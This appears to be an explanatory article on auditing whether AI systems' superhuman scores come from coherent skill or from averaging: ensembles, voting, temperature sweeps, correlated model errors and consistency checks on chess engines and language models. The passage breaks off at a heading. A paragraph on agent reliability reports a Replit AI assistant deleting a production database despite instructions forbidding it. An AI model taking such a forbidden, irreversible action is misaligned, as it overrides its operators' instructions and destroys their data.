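# How to audit whether an AI system's superhuman performance reflects coherent specialisation or aggregated noise

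## Two explanations for a superhuman score

An AI system is superhuman in a domain when it outperforms human experts. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players years ago, and language models now beat specialists on many written tests. A superhuman score can come from a system that has learned how the domain works, or from one whose mistakes are scattered and cancel out when someone combines many answers. An audit tries to find out how much of the score each explanation accounts for.

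King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced for example that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The technical paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 published cases into an exercise in which a doctor or an AI system starts from two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. The 21 physicians who took part averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

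MAI-DxO has one language model, OpenAI's o3, play five doctors who confer. With a single run per case, meaning one attempt from prompt to final answer, the simulated panel diagnosed 81.9% of cases correctly. The headline figure of 85.5% came from an ensemble, a system whose answer combines several runs or several models. Several panels worked on each case separately, and another panel chose the final diagnosis from their answers. This method is looser than counting votes, but it is also meant to keep one panel's mistake out of the final answer.

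The ensemble added 3.6 points here. Plain o3 with a short prompt already scored 78.6%, so the lead over the best physician does not depend on the ensemble. Gemini Ultra's lead over human experts did depend on combining answers. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the model, gives a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, just above an expert level of 89.8%. For that score, Google sampled 32 reasoned answers per question and used the most common one if enough of them agreed, or a single direct answer if they did not. With one direct answer to every question, the model scored 84.0%, below the expert level.

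### What separates the two

A system has coherent specialisation when its skill in a domain rests on structure it applies in the same way to related cases. For example, a diagnostic system has it if the reasoning that identifies a kidney disease in one patient also identifies it in another whose chart lists the same symptoms in a different order. Aggregated noise is a strong score that arises because scattered errors cancel across many combined outputs or sources, though the combined answer may still be good.

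The distinction matters only if the system will be used on cases that the test did not include. Learned structure carries over to related cases, but error cancellation carries over only if the new errors scatter as the old ones did, and on harder questions they may not. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each medical question. On an expert-level set, all eight agreed in the first round on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

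A separate worry is that a system with an excellent average score can still give a few terrible answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. It found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which cannot affect who is winning, shifted the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Such positions are uncommon, and the engine's results over whole games would not reveal them.

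Some actions can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An AI agent, a system that carries out actions as well as writing text, usually gets only one run on a live database. The operator could pay to generate five plans and hold a vote before that run. Otherwise, the figure that matters is single-run accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right on one attempt, before any voting, averaging or selection.

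### Where averaging enters

Aggregation is most visible when the system is used, after training has finished. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the two standard rules for turning many sampled answers into one. A majority vote returns the most common answer, though on the hardest problems in *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) that answer frequently had less than half the votes. Reward selection has a separate scoring model rate every attempt and keeps the one with the highest rating. This is not really averaging, since the scoring model may add knowledge that counting votes could not. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule produced the published answer.

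Runs of the same model differ because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one. Temperature sets how random that draw is. If a model gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, at temperature 1 it answers "Lyon" four times in ten, and at temperature 0 it always answers "Paris".

This setting also exposes averaging that happened in training. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hundred experts on a fictional world. Each expert had a fifth of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A small language model trained on their writings got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1. The model had learned the spread of the experts' answers, and low temperature selected the most common one. This is denoising, improvement that comes from cancelling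 independent errors without any new knowledge. The paper describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources, which are drawing on whichever source knows the subject and combining what separate sources know. An auditor can't detect denoising of this kind by counting runs, because a single run already gives the experts' most common answer.

Averaging happens a third time when somebody computes the score. Suppose two systems each average 80% on a hundred yes-or-no tasks. System A solves the same eighty every time and always fails the other twenty. System B has an 80% chance of solving each task, independently from run to run. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A five-run majority vote leaves A at 80% and raises B to about 94%, so running a task again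 helps only with B. A user of A could at least learn which twenty tasks not to give it.

Some scoring methods go further and count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. B would then reach 99.97% with five attempts. The effect is also large in practice. *Funnel of Thoughts* cites a gap of more than 50 percentage points on hard problems between one attempt and the best of many. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled well over a hundred runs of several models on FrontierMath, the research group's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. That figure is a sensible measure of what is within reach, but it would be a poor estimate of how many problems any one run will solve.

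The two explanations are compatible. A system may have learned a sound procedure but make occasional errors, which voting removes. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each independent run were right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a five-way majority would be right about 32% of the time. A high voted score is therefore some evidence that single runs lean towards the truth, and the harder question is why they do. For MAI-DxO, the ensemble accounts for only a small part of the score. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether o3's 78.6% reflects an understanding of disease or the pooled opinion of the medical writing in its training data.

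### Better than which humans?

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that the claims made at the time about language understanding rested on unfair comparisons with people. "Superhuman" can mean better than the median expert, the best expert, or a group of experts. The group can be a team that confers, a panel that votes, or a pool that gets credit whenever one member is right.

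Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a small 2025 competition in which the choice of human baseline determined whether the model outscored the humans. About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, against 19% for the average team, a lead of less than one problem. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Epoch AI cautions that the combined score gives the humans "multiple shots on goal" while the model had a single attempt, and puts the fair human baseline somewhere between 19% and 35%.

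The same thing happened in a test on tropical diseases. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024) compared Gemini with the five highest-scoring of seven experts. On the same multiple-choice questions, the model beat the experts' total score, did no better or worse than their majority vote, and lost to them when a question counted as correct if any one expert got it right. Similarly, in forecasting, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals nearly tied with a team of the ten best AI bots, even though four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

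It seems only fair to compare a machine's majority-vote score with a human majority-vote score. Majority voting consistently raised human accuracy in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), but the physicians in the MAI-DxO comparison were all generalists working without search engines or colleagues. Nori and colleagues ask whether the proper comparison is an individual doctor or a hospital-like team. Pooling human answers doesn't always improve accuracy, though. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had fifteen experienced practitioners predict the winners of past A/B tests, online trials that compare two versions of a design. Individually they were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote did no better, with 24 of 50 correct, because they shared the same errors.

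Some baselines are composites that don't represent any one expert. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, has at least two experts attempt each task and keeps the best attempt, so a system that beats the baseline on every task has done more than beat any one of them. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) built its 89.8% baseline for MMLU from the scores of exam-takers at the 95th percentile, with educated guesses where no such scores existed. Gemini Ultra beat this partly estimated baseline by about a quarter of a point.

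A test's maximum score can also prevent a model from outscoring the best humans. In July 2026 two Chinese companies' models scored 100% on the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the models could at best tie with them. Open problems don't have this limit. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a September 2026 benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. The human baseline is therefore zero, and a claim to have passed it needs little further explanation.

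### Measuring the difference

The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Bias is the part of the error that remains in a system's average answer, and variance is the part that comes from answers differing between runs on the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, explain the pair with a multiple-choice question: a biased model keeps picking one particular wrong option, and a high-variance model wanders among the options. With squared error the two add up exactly,

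error = bias² + variance.

If two runs forecast 0.6 and 0.8 for an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast is 0.7, so 0.09 of that mean is squared bias and the remaining 0.01 is variance. Publishing the average forecast would remove the variance but not the bias. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the fraction of total error that is variance, which is a tenth in this example.

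A consistency check tests whether answers to related questions obey a rule that the true answers must obey. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. If it puts Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage below 50%, at least one of the two answers is wrong, regardless of how Argentina performs. A held-out test uses cases that were not used for training, tuning or selecting the reported result. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent of their 304 cases from the developers until the methods were final, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest.

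People disagree about which evidence should count most in telling the two explanations apart. Some regard averaging as a real source of skill, so they consider a score achieved that way legitimate. Advocates of consistency checks answer that a system with a real grasp of a domain should not contradict itself about it. Those who analyse error in terms of bias and variance would run the system repeatedly and estimate how much of the error disappears when the runs are averaged. Others would test the system outside the domain where it performed well, because learned structure should survive a change of cases better than a lucky fit. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks want to find the structure itself and see the answers change when they alter it.

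## The case that averaging produces real skill

One defence of averaging concedes that the performance comes from aggregated noise, but holds that a better combined answer still makes a better system, whatever its parts do. On this view, a system is whatever produces the answer that people act on, so if that takes ten runs and a vote, the vote is part of the system. A patient whom an ensemble diagnoses correctly is no worse off because two of its panels got the disease wrong.

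Defenders of the view can also object to the word "noise". A vote over a million coin tosses is no better than a single toss, so voting helps only when single runs already tend towards the correct answer. That tendency is knowledge, even if it is weak, and voting makes it usable.

### How much a crowd can gain

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives the gain for votes. Suppose an odd number n of voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

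C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the majority's accuracy. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, a gain of about five points.

Of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter, provided that the voters' errors are independent.

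For numerical answers, such as forecasts, the useful quantity is the variance of the average. Let each of n answers have variance s², and let every pair of answers have correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of s², one for each answer, and n(n − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same, so shared error sets a floor that extra answers can't lower. With r = 0, a hundred answers cut the variance to 1% of its original value. With r = 0.4, they cut it to 40.6%, and a million answers would cut it only to about 40%.

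A third result needs no assumption about independence:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − their spread,

where the spread is the members' average squared distance from their own average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three guesses are 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses themselves average 105, and their spread around that is 350. The average guess has a squared error of 375 − 350 = 25, better than any single guess.

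If the guesses are 110, 120 and 130 instead, the members' average error is about 467 and the spread is only 67, so the combined error is 400. The identity guarantees that the combined guess is never worse than its members are on average, but here the guess of 110 is much better than the combined guess, with an error of only 100. Much of the later argument about ensembles depends on whether one compares them with their average member or their best one.

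### Beating the experts who supplied the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed how a model could do this averaging during training. They call the result transcendence, meaning that the model outperforms every expert whose output it learned to imitate.

If all the experts contribute equally on every kind of question, imitation alone can't produce a model that outperforms the best of them. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as a randomly chosen expert would, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest. The improvement has to come from sampling at low temperature.

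The simplest case has only one expert, who usually knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model trained on this expert will outperform the expert at any sufficiently low temperature. In a chess position with 20 legal moves, one of them best, an expert who moves at random 90% of the time still plays the best move 14.5% of the time (10% on purpose and 4.5% by luck) and each other move 4.5% of the time. A model that imitates this expert perfectly is just as bad at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it always plays the expert's most frequent move, which is the best one. The same holds for several experts who are each perfect in their own area and guess elsewhere, because their guesses are spread across many answers and the right answer remains the most likely.

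To test this, the researchers trained three small language models on the move lists of human games from the website Lichess, without showing them a board or the rules. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they learned from.

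Lowering the temperature improved the 1000-rated model's play by helping it avoid blunders. Its chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The third model failed to beat its 1500-rated sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. Their data fit this explanation, since stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. If they are right, denoising stops working when the sources share the same habitual mistakes. A 1500 rating is also far below superhuman, and the researchers acknowledge that denoising is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those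 of a human expert.

### Three routes past the sources

Abreu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, asked in 2025 what else could enable a model to outperform its sources. They describe three routes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. They studied all three in the same fictional world, which they made by replacing the names in a network of real Wikidata facts with invented ones, so a model could not have seen any of the facts before. When the simulated experts held false beliefs, the errors were always of the right type, such as one country in place of another.

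In the denoising experiment, each of the hundred experts wrote about everything but had only 20% of the facts right. Most experts were wrong about nearly every fact, yet the model's accuracy was over 80%. This is possible because the right answer needs only to be the most common one. If 20 experts name the right country and the other 80 spread their answers over two hundred wrong ones, no wrong country gets more than a few votes. With only four countries to choose from, the 80 would split about 27 to each wrong answer, so every wrong answer would get more votes than the right one.

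Selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as they mostly keep quiet about it. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the model is to outperform both:

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r_a and r_b are the experts' expected scores on a question, g_a and g_b are the shares of the writing on it that come from each, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, each expert must tend to write more where that expert is better. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, and a doctor the reverse. On a test with equal parts of each, both score 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If they write equal amounts about everything, it scores 70% and gains nothing. (The condition is necessary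 but not sufficient. An expert who is better at everything and writes more about everything satisfies it, and no mixture can beat that expert.)

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert knowledge of just 1% or 10% of the world. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and it did better when the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. The model does not need to judge anyone's competence, because lawyers supply most of the text about law.

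Generalisation is the only route that produces answers none of the sources had. The test questions joined two facts that no single expert knew together. For example, "Which language do people speak in the country where this author was born?" joins a birthplace and a language. The model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly and had also seen 80,000 joined facts in which one expert knew both halves. It scored 34% on new combinations across experts, compared with 20% for guessing from simple statistical shortcuts. Rewriting the single facts in more varied words raised the score to 37%, but rewriting the joined facts did not change it.

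Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because the model then looks up two facts in turn, each known to some expert. The case for averaging is therefore strong for denoising, fairly good for selection and weak for generalisation. A model that combines facts its sources never combined has applied a rule to new cases, which is much closer to coherent specialisation than to averaging.

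### A temperature sweep as an audit test

These results suggest a test that takes little compute, which is to lower the model's temperature and measure how much its accuracy improves. Changing the temperature to T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% probability and six wrong answers 10% each. At temperature 1 it is right 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it is right 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, of the time, and at 0.25 it is right 98% of the time. If the model had started with 97% on the right answer, lowering the temperature could have added at most three percentage points.

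An auditor can run the same tasks at several temperatures and plot the accuracy. At temperature 1, accuracy is the average probability of a right answer, and at temperature 0 it is the share of tasks on which the right answer is the most probable. The difference estimates how much of the score comes from suppressing scattered errors. The plot also partly separates denoising from selection. In the lawyer-and-doctor example, the model already scores 82% at temperature 1, which is higher than either source.

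The scatter behind a steep curve may come from experts who disagreed or from a sampler that occasionally makes an error in the middle of a long answer, and the curve alone can't distinguish the two. If a model has a sound procedure but each word of a 500-word answer carries a 0.1% risk of an error that ruins the answer, the model will finish correctly only about 61% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it would always be correct, but the improvement wouldn't come from averaging over experts.

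Language models also apply temperature one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which differs from sharpening complete answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2026) gives a small example in which a model starts with token *a* 60% of the time and token *b* 40% of the time. The continuation is fairly predictable after *a* and uncertain after *b*. Halving the temperature reduces the probability of answers that begin with *b* to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers, which is the same degree of sharpening, reduces it to 21%. An auditor should therefore take a vote over complete runs as well as adjusting the temperature.

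The same researchers measured how much several models improved on problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, when the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 50% to 70%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.6 points, and a DeepSeek mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning gained nothing.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers so that it gives them more often, which also makes its output less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that as this training went on, the probabilities for a model's first token became steadily more concentrated and its answers became more alike. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the base model, before reinforcement learning, lost accuracy above temperature 1, while the trained model's accuracy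 stayed fairly stable.

A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model has learned something that leaves little room for error or that training did the averaging in advance. Potraghloo and colleagues show that training can do this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without an answer key, to favour the complete answers to which its original version assigned the highest probability. Its accuracy at temperature 1 rose from 50% to 73%, and lowering the temperature then added only 5 points, compared with 20 before the training. An auditor who saw only the new model would find a much flatter curve and might credit the model with structure it did not have. The method also added 4.4 points to the DeepSeek model's accuracy, so even a completely flat curve does not show that all the noise has been removed.

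Reinforcement learning does more than sharpen a model's existing answers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares two rewards under the same training procedure, one for correct answers and one for answers that were already likely under the base model. The second reward gave limited gains, and training with it tended to collapse if continued, partly because the likeliest answers were very short. On harder problems, sharpening a model's answers without further training performed worse than ordinary sampling.

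In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) located the difference more precisely. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's single-run accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model did not reproduce this gain. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%. Using the base model's own first choice at such positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from choosing different tokens rather than from choosing more firmly.

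Reinforcement learning thus makes the sweep less informative. A steep curve is still good evidence of denoising, but a flat one means little unless the auditor can also test the model from before reinforcement learning. If that earlier model isn't available, it helps to raise the trained model's temperature until its output is as varied as a base model's, a comparison that *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also made.

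### When models make the same mistakes

The main objection is that language models lack the independence of Condorcet's voters, because they learn from much of the same text and companies train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

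Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much independence is lost when judges make correlated errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were scored against the verdict of a hundred human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the variance of a mean, n votes with average correlation r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for this panel. Adding judges with the same correlation could not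 raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6. Ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task.

If the nine model judges had made independent errors at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The panel reached 72.0%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

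The most extreme case comes from stock picking. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large companies. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from three independent voters. The sample is small, and the correlation is high because nearly all the calls on which the three could be compared were unanimous recommendations to buy, so the models were right or wrong together.

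Even knowing how the errors of each pair of models correlate is not enough to predict how well a vote will do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that a vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, must fail whenever every model is wrong, and proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often that happens. For example, suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. All three fail the first, and each fails a different one of the others alone. Every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the pairwise correlations are zero. The majority gets three questions right. Now suppose instead that nobody fails the first question and a different pair fails each of the others. The error rates and correlations are the same, but the majority gets only one question right. Chen found that all 67 models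 studied failed together on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, more than twice the rate that the pairwise figures implied.

Defenders of averaging can reasonably reply that the objection undermines the 98% forecast for 101 independent voters, but not a measured score. If an ensemble gets 85.5% of cases right on a held-out test, that score already reflects any correlation between its members. Comparing the ensemble with its best member is also a little unfair, because identifying the best member requires an answer key. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on their own, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random.

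Choosing an ensemble's members well can also reduce the correlation between their errors. Chen compared an ensemble of different models of similar quality with repeated runs of the single best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated runs. With three answers on each side, the mixed ensemble scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

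The error correlation of 0.80 makes it hard to attribute a superhuman score to averaging repeated runs of one model. At that correlation, any number of runs is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent votes, so if the ensemble is very good, the single runs must already be nearly as good. Averaging is a more plausible explanation when it happened during training, over many human sources whose mistakes had less in common.

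An ensemble's score also holds only for the kind of question it was measured on. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly when the options were given, but every model got the same ten questions wrong when they were removed.

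## The case that a skilled system must not contradict itself

Measuring accuracy requires correct answers to compare against, and nobody has these for some tasks where AI systems outperform people. No grandmaster can tell whether a chess engine is right to give White a 62% chance in a complicated position, and a forecast about 2035 can't be checked until 2035. Advocates of consistency checks look for contradictions instead, because coherent specialisation should make a system's answers to related questions consistent with each other, even when nobody can grade them.

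By contrast, a system that has only pooled its sources may contradict itself. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a model that learns from two authors who write equal amounts. One always affirms a claim and the other always denies it. Each writes in their own style 70% of the time and in the other's style 30% of the time. A model that has learned these texts perfectly will give the claim a 70% probability if the question comes in the first author's style, and 30% if it comes in the second's. More data won't close the gap, because those are the correct odds for how such a text continues. The model's probabilities are consistent within either style, so an auditor who suspects pooled opinion has to ask the same question in different styles.

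Dragonevskiy put the same claims to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. The probabilities the model gave in the two languages differed by more than 50 percentage points for 13% of the claims. The model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and very inconsistent about which of two mountains is higher. That fits the argument, although a change of language could also make a model's answers inconsistent for other reasons.

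### Proving an error without knowing the answer

Fluri and colleagues gave the idea a general form in 2023. A check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ),

where the x's are the questions and the y's are their true answers. For example, one question asks whether more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and another asks whether half or fewer will be. P holds because the second question negates the first. Q requires the two probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model answers 50% and 70%, it has broken a rule that the true answers cannot break, so at least one of its answers is wrong. The check doesn't show which one. (For probabilities, "wrong" means that no single view of the future could support both answers.)

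A contradiction proves an error only if the consistency rule it breaks is valid. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase questions and then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, but they concede that they may have missed some faulty pairs. One of their own examples asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below half "by 2035" and then "before 2035", which a strict reader could take as two different deadlines.

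One violation shows that a system is inconsistent, but a system that passes a thousand checks could still fail the next. Auditors cannot check everything, because even thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a whole set of probabilities for consistency is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large set. In practice, auditors check small groups of questions. A system can also be consistently wrong. For example, an engine that rated every chess position a draw would pass every chess check below.

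### Four checks on a superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). A neural network judges individual positions, and a search looks ahead through the likely moves. Fluri and colleagues let it search 400 positions per rating, which is enough for superhuman play, and tested four rules:

- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning.
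- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the turn to move, does not change the prospects of the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it does not change the rating.
- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends should barely change the rating.

The table gives the share of positions where Leela's ratings differed by more than each amount. A gap of 0.5 is the difference between a certain draw and a 50% chance of a win with a 50% chance of a draw.

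| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the other three, which use positions from master games. Its positions were random arrangements of eight pieces, and the researchers took the largest difference among seven versions of each board. Even so, Leela badly misjudged about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) in at least one orientation. In one master game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move it had recommended.

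Leela is therefore almost always consistent, with rare and sometimes severe exceptions. It seems more sensible to treat coherence as a rate than as something a system has or lacks.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. With no look-ahead, 3.2% of positions failed by more than 0.5, about a hundred times as many as with the standard search. Much of Leela's consistency therefore comes from the search. Since this kind of search averages the network's evaluations of many later positions, some of the improvement may come from averaging out noise in those evaluations.

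Random sampling also understates how bad the worst failures are. To find worse failures, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards, keeps those whose ratings change most after a half-turn, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. It found rating gaps above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate of a random search. It found fewer gaps above 0.05 than the random search, 8.9% against 15.0%, because it selects for large ones. An auditor needs a random sample to estimate how often a system fails and a targeted search to find its worst failures.

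Playing strength doesn't determine consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish until each was about as strong as Leela. One judged positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by human experts. Swapping the sides changed the neural network version's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of positions, compared with 0.2% for the version with human rules. The version with human rules had to search about fifty times as many positions to reach that strength, and its advantage in consistency disappeared when the researchers cut its search to match the other's.

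Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, conclude that such contradictions are "not a bug, but a feature" of how modern engines search. They repeated an earlier study that had let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead. With deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish became much more consistent, and for any given position they found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped. Most of the contradictions came from the order in which Stockfish examines the legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, so a short search explores different lines.

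This seems right as an account of the cause, but a user who stops at a shallow depth still gets a wrong rating. Even at a depth of twenty half-moves, in a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish rated White ahead by two-thirds of a pawn and then, with the sides swapped, rated Black ahead by more than two pawns. Martin and colleagues do show that a violation need not mean that a system lacks the relevant structure. An auditor can tell the cases apart by repeating each failed check with more computation. If the contradiction disappears, the search was too short; otherwise, the problem lies elsewhere.

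### Language models that contradict themselves

Fluri and colleagues found far more contradictions in the language models of 2023. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse over time, although a record can only improve. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. In a check that used rephrased questions, random variation in the answers to an identical question explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies.

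Those models are long out of date, but newer ones fail similar checks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate chess positions. They counted two ratings as consistent if they differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of 500 positions when the researchers replaced the usual chess notation with a description in words, but on under 3% when they rotated pawnless boards by half a turn. No model exceeded 10.6% on the rotated boards.

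The models often called the rotated positions illegal. In 818 answers they stated that one side had more than one king, though every board had exactly one king of each colour. They seem to have misread the notation, in which case they never evaluated the position. The test is limited because five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning and the pawnless boards were unlike anything in a normal game. Still, GPT-5.1's two results show that passing one check is little evidence of passing another, even when both test the same skill.

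### Putting a price on a contradiction

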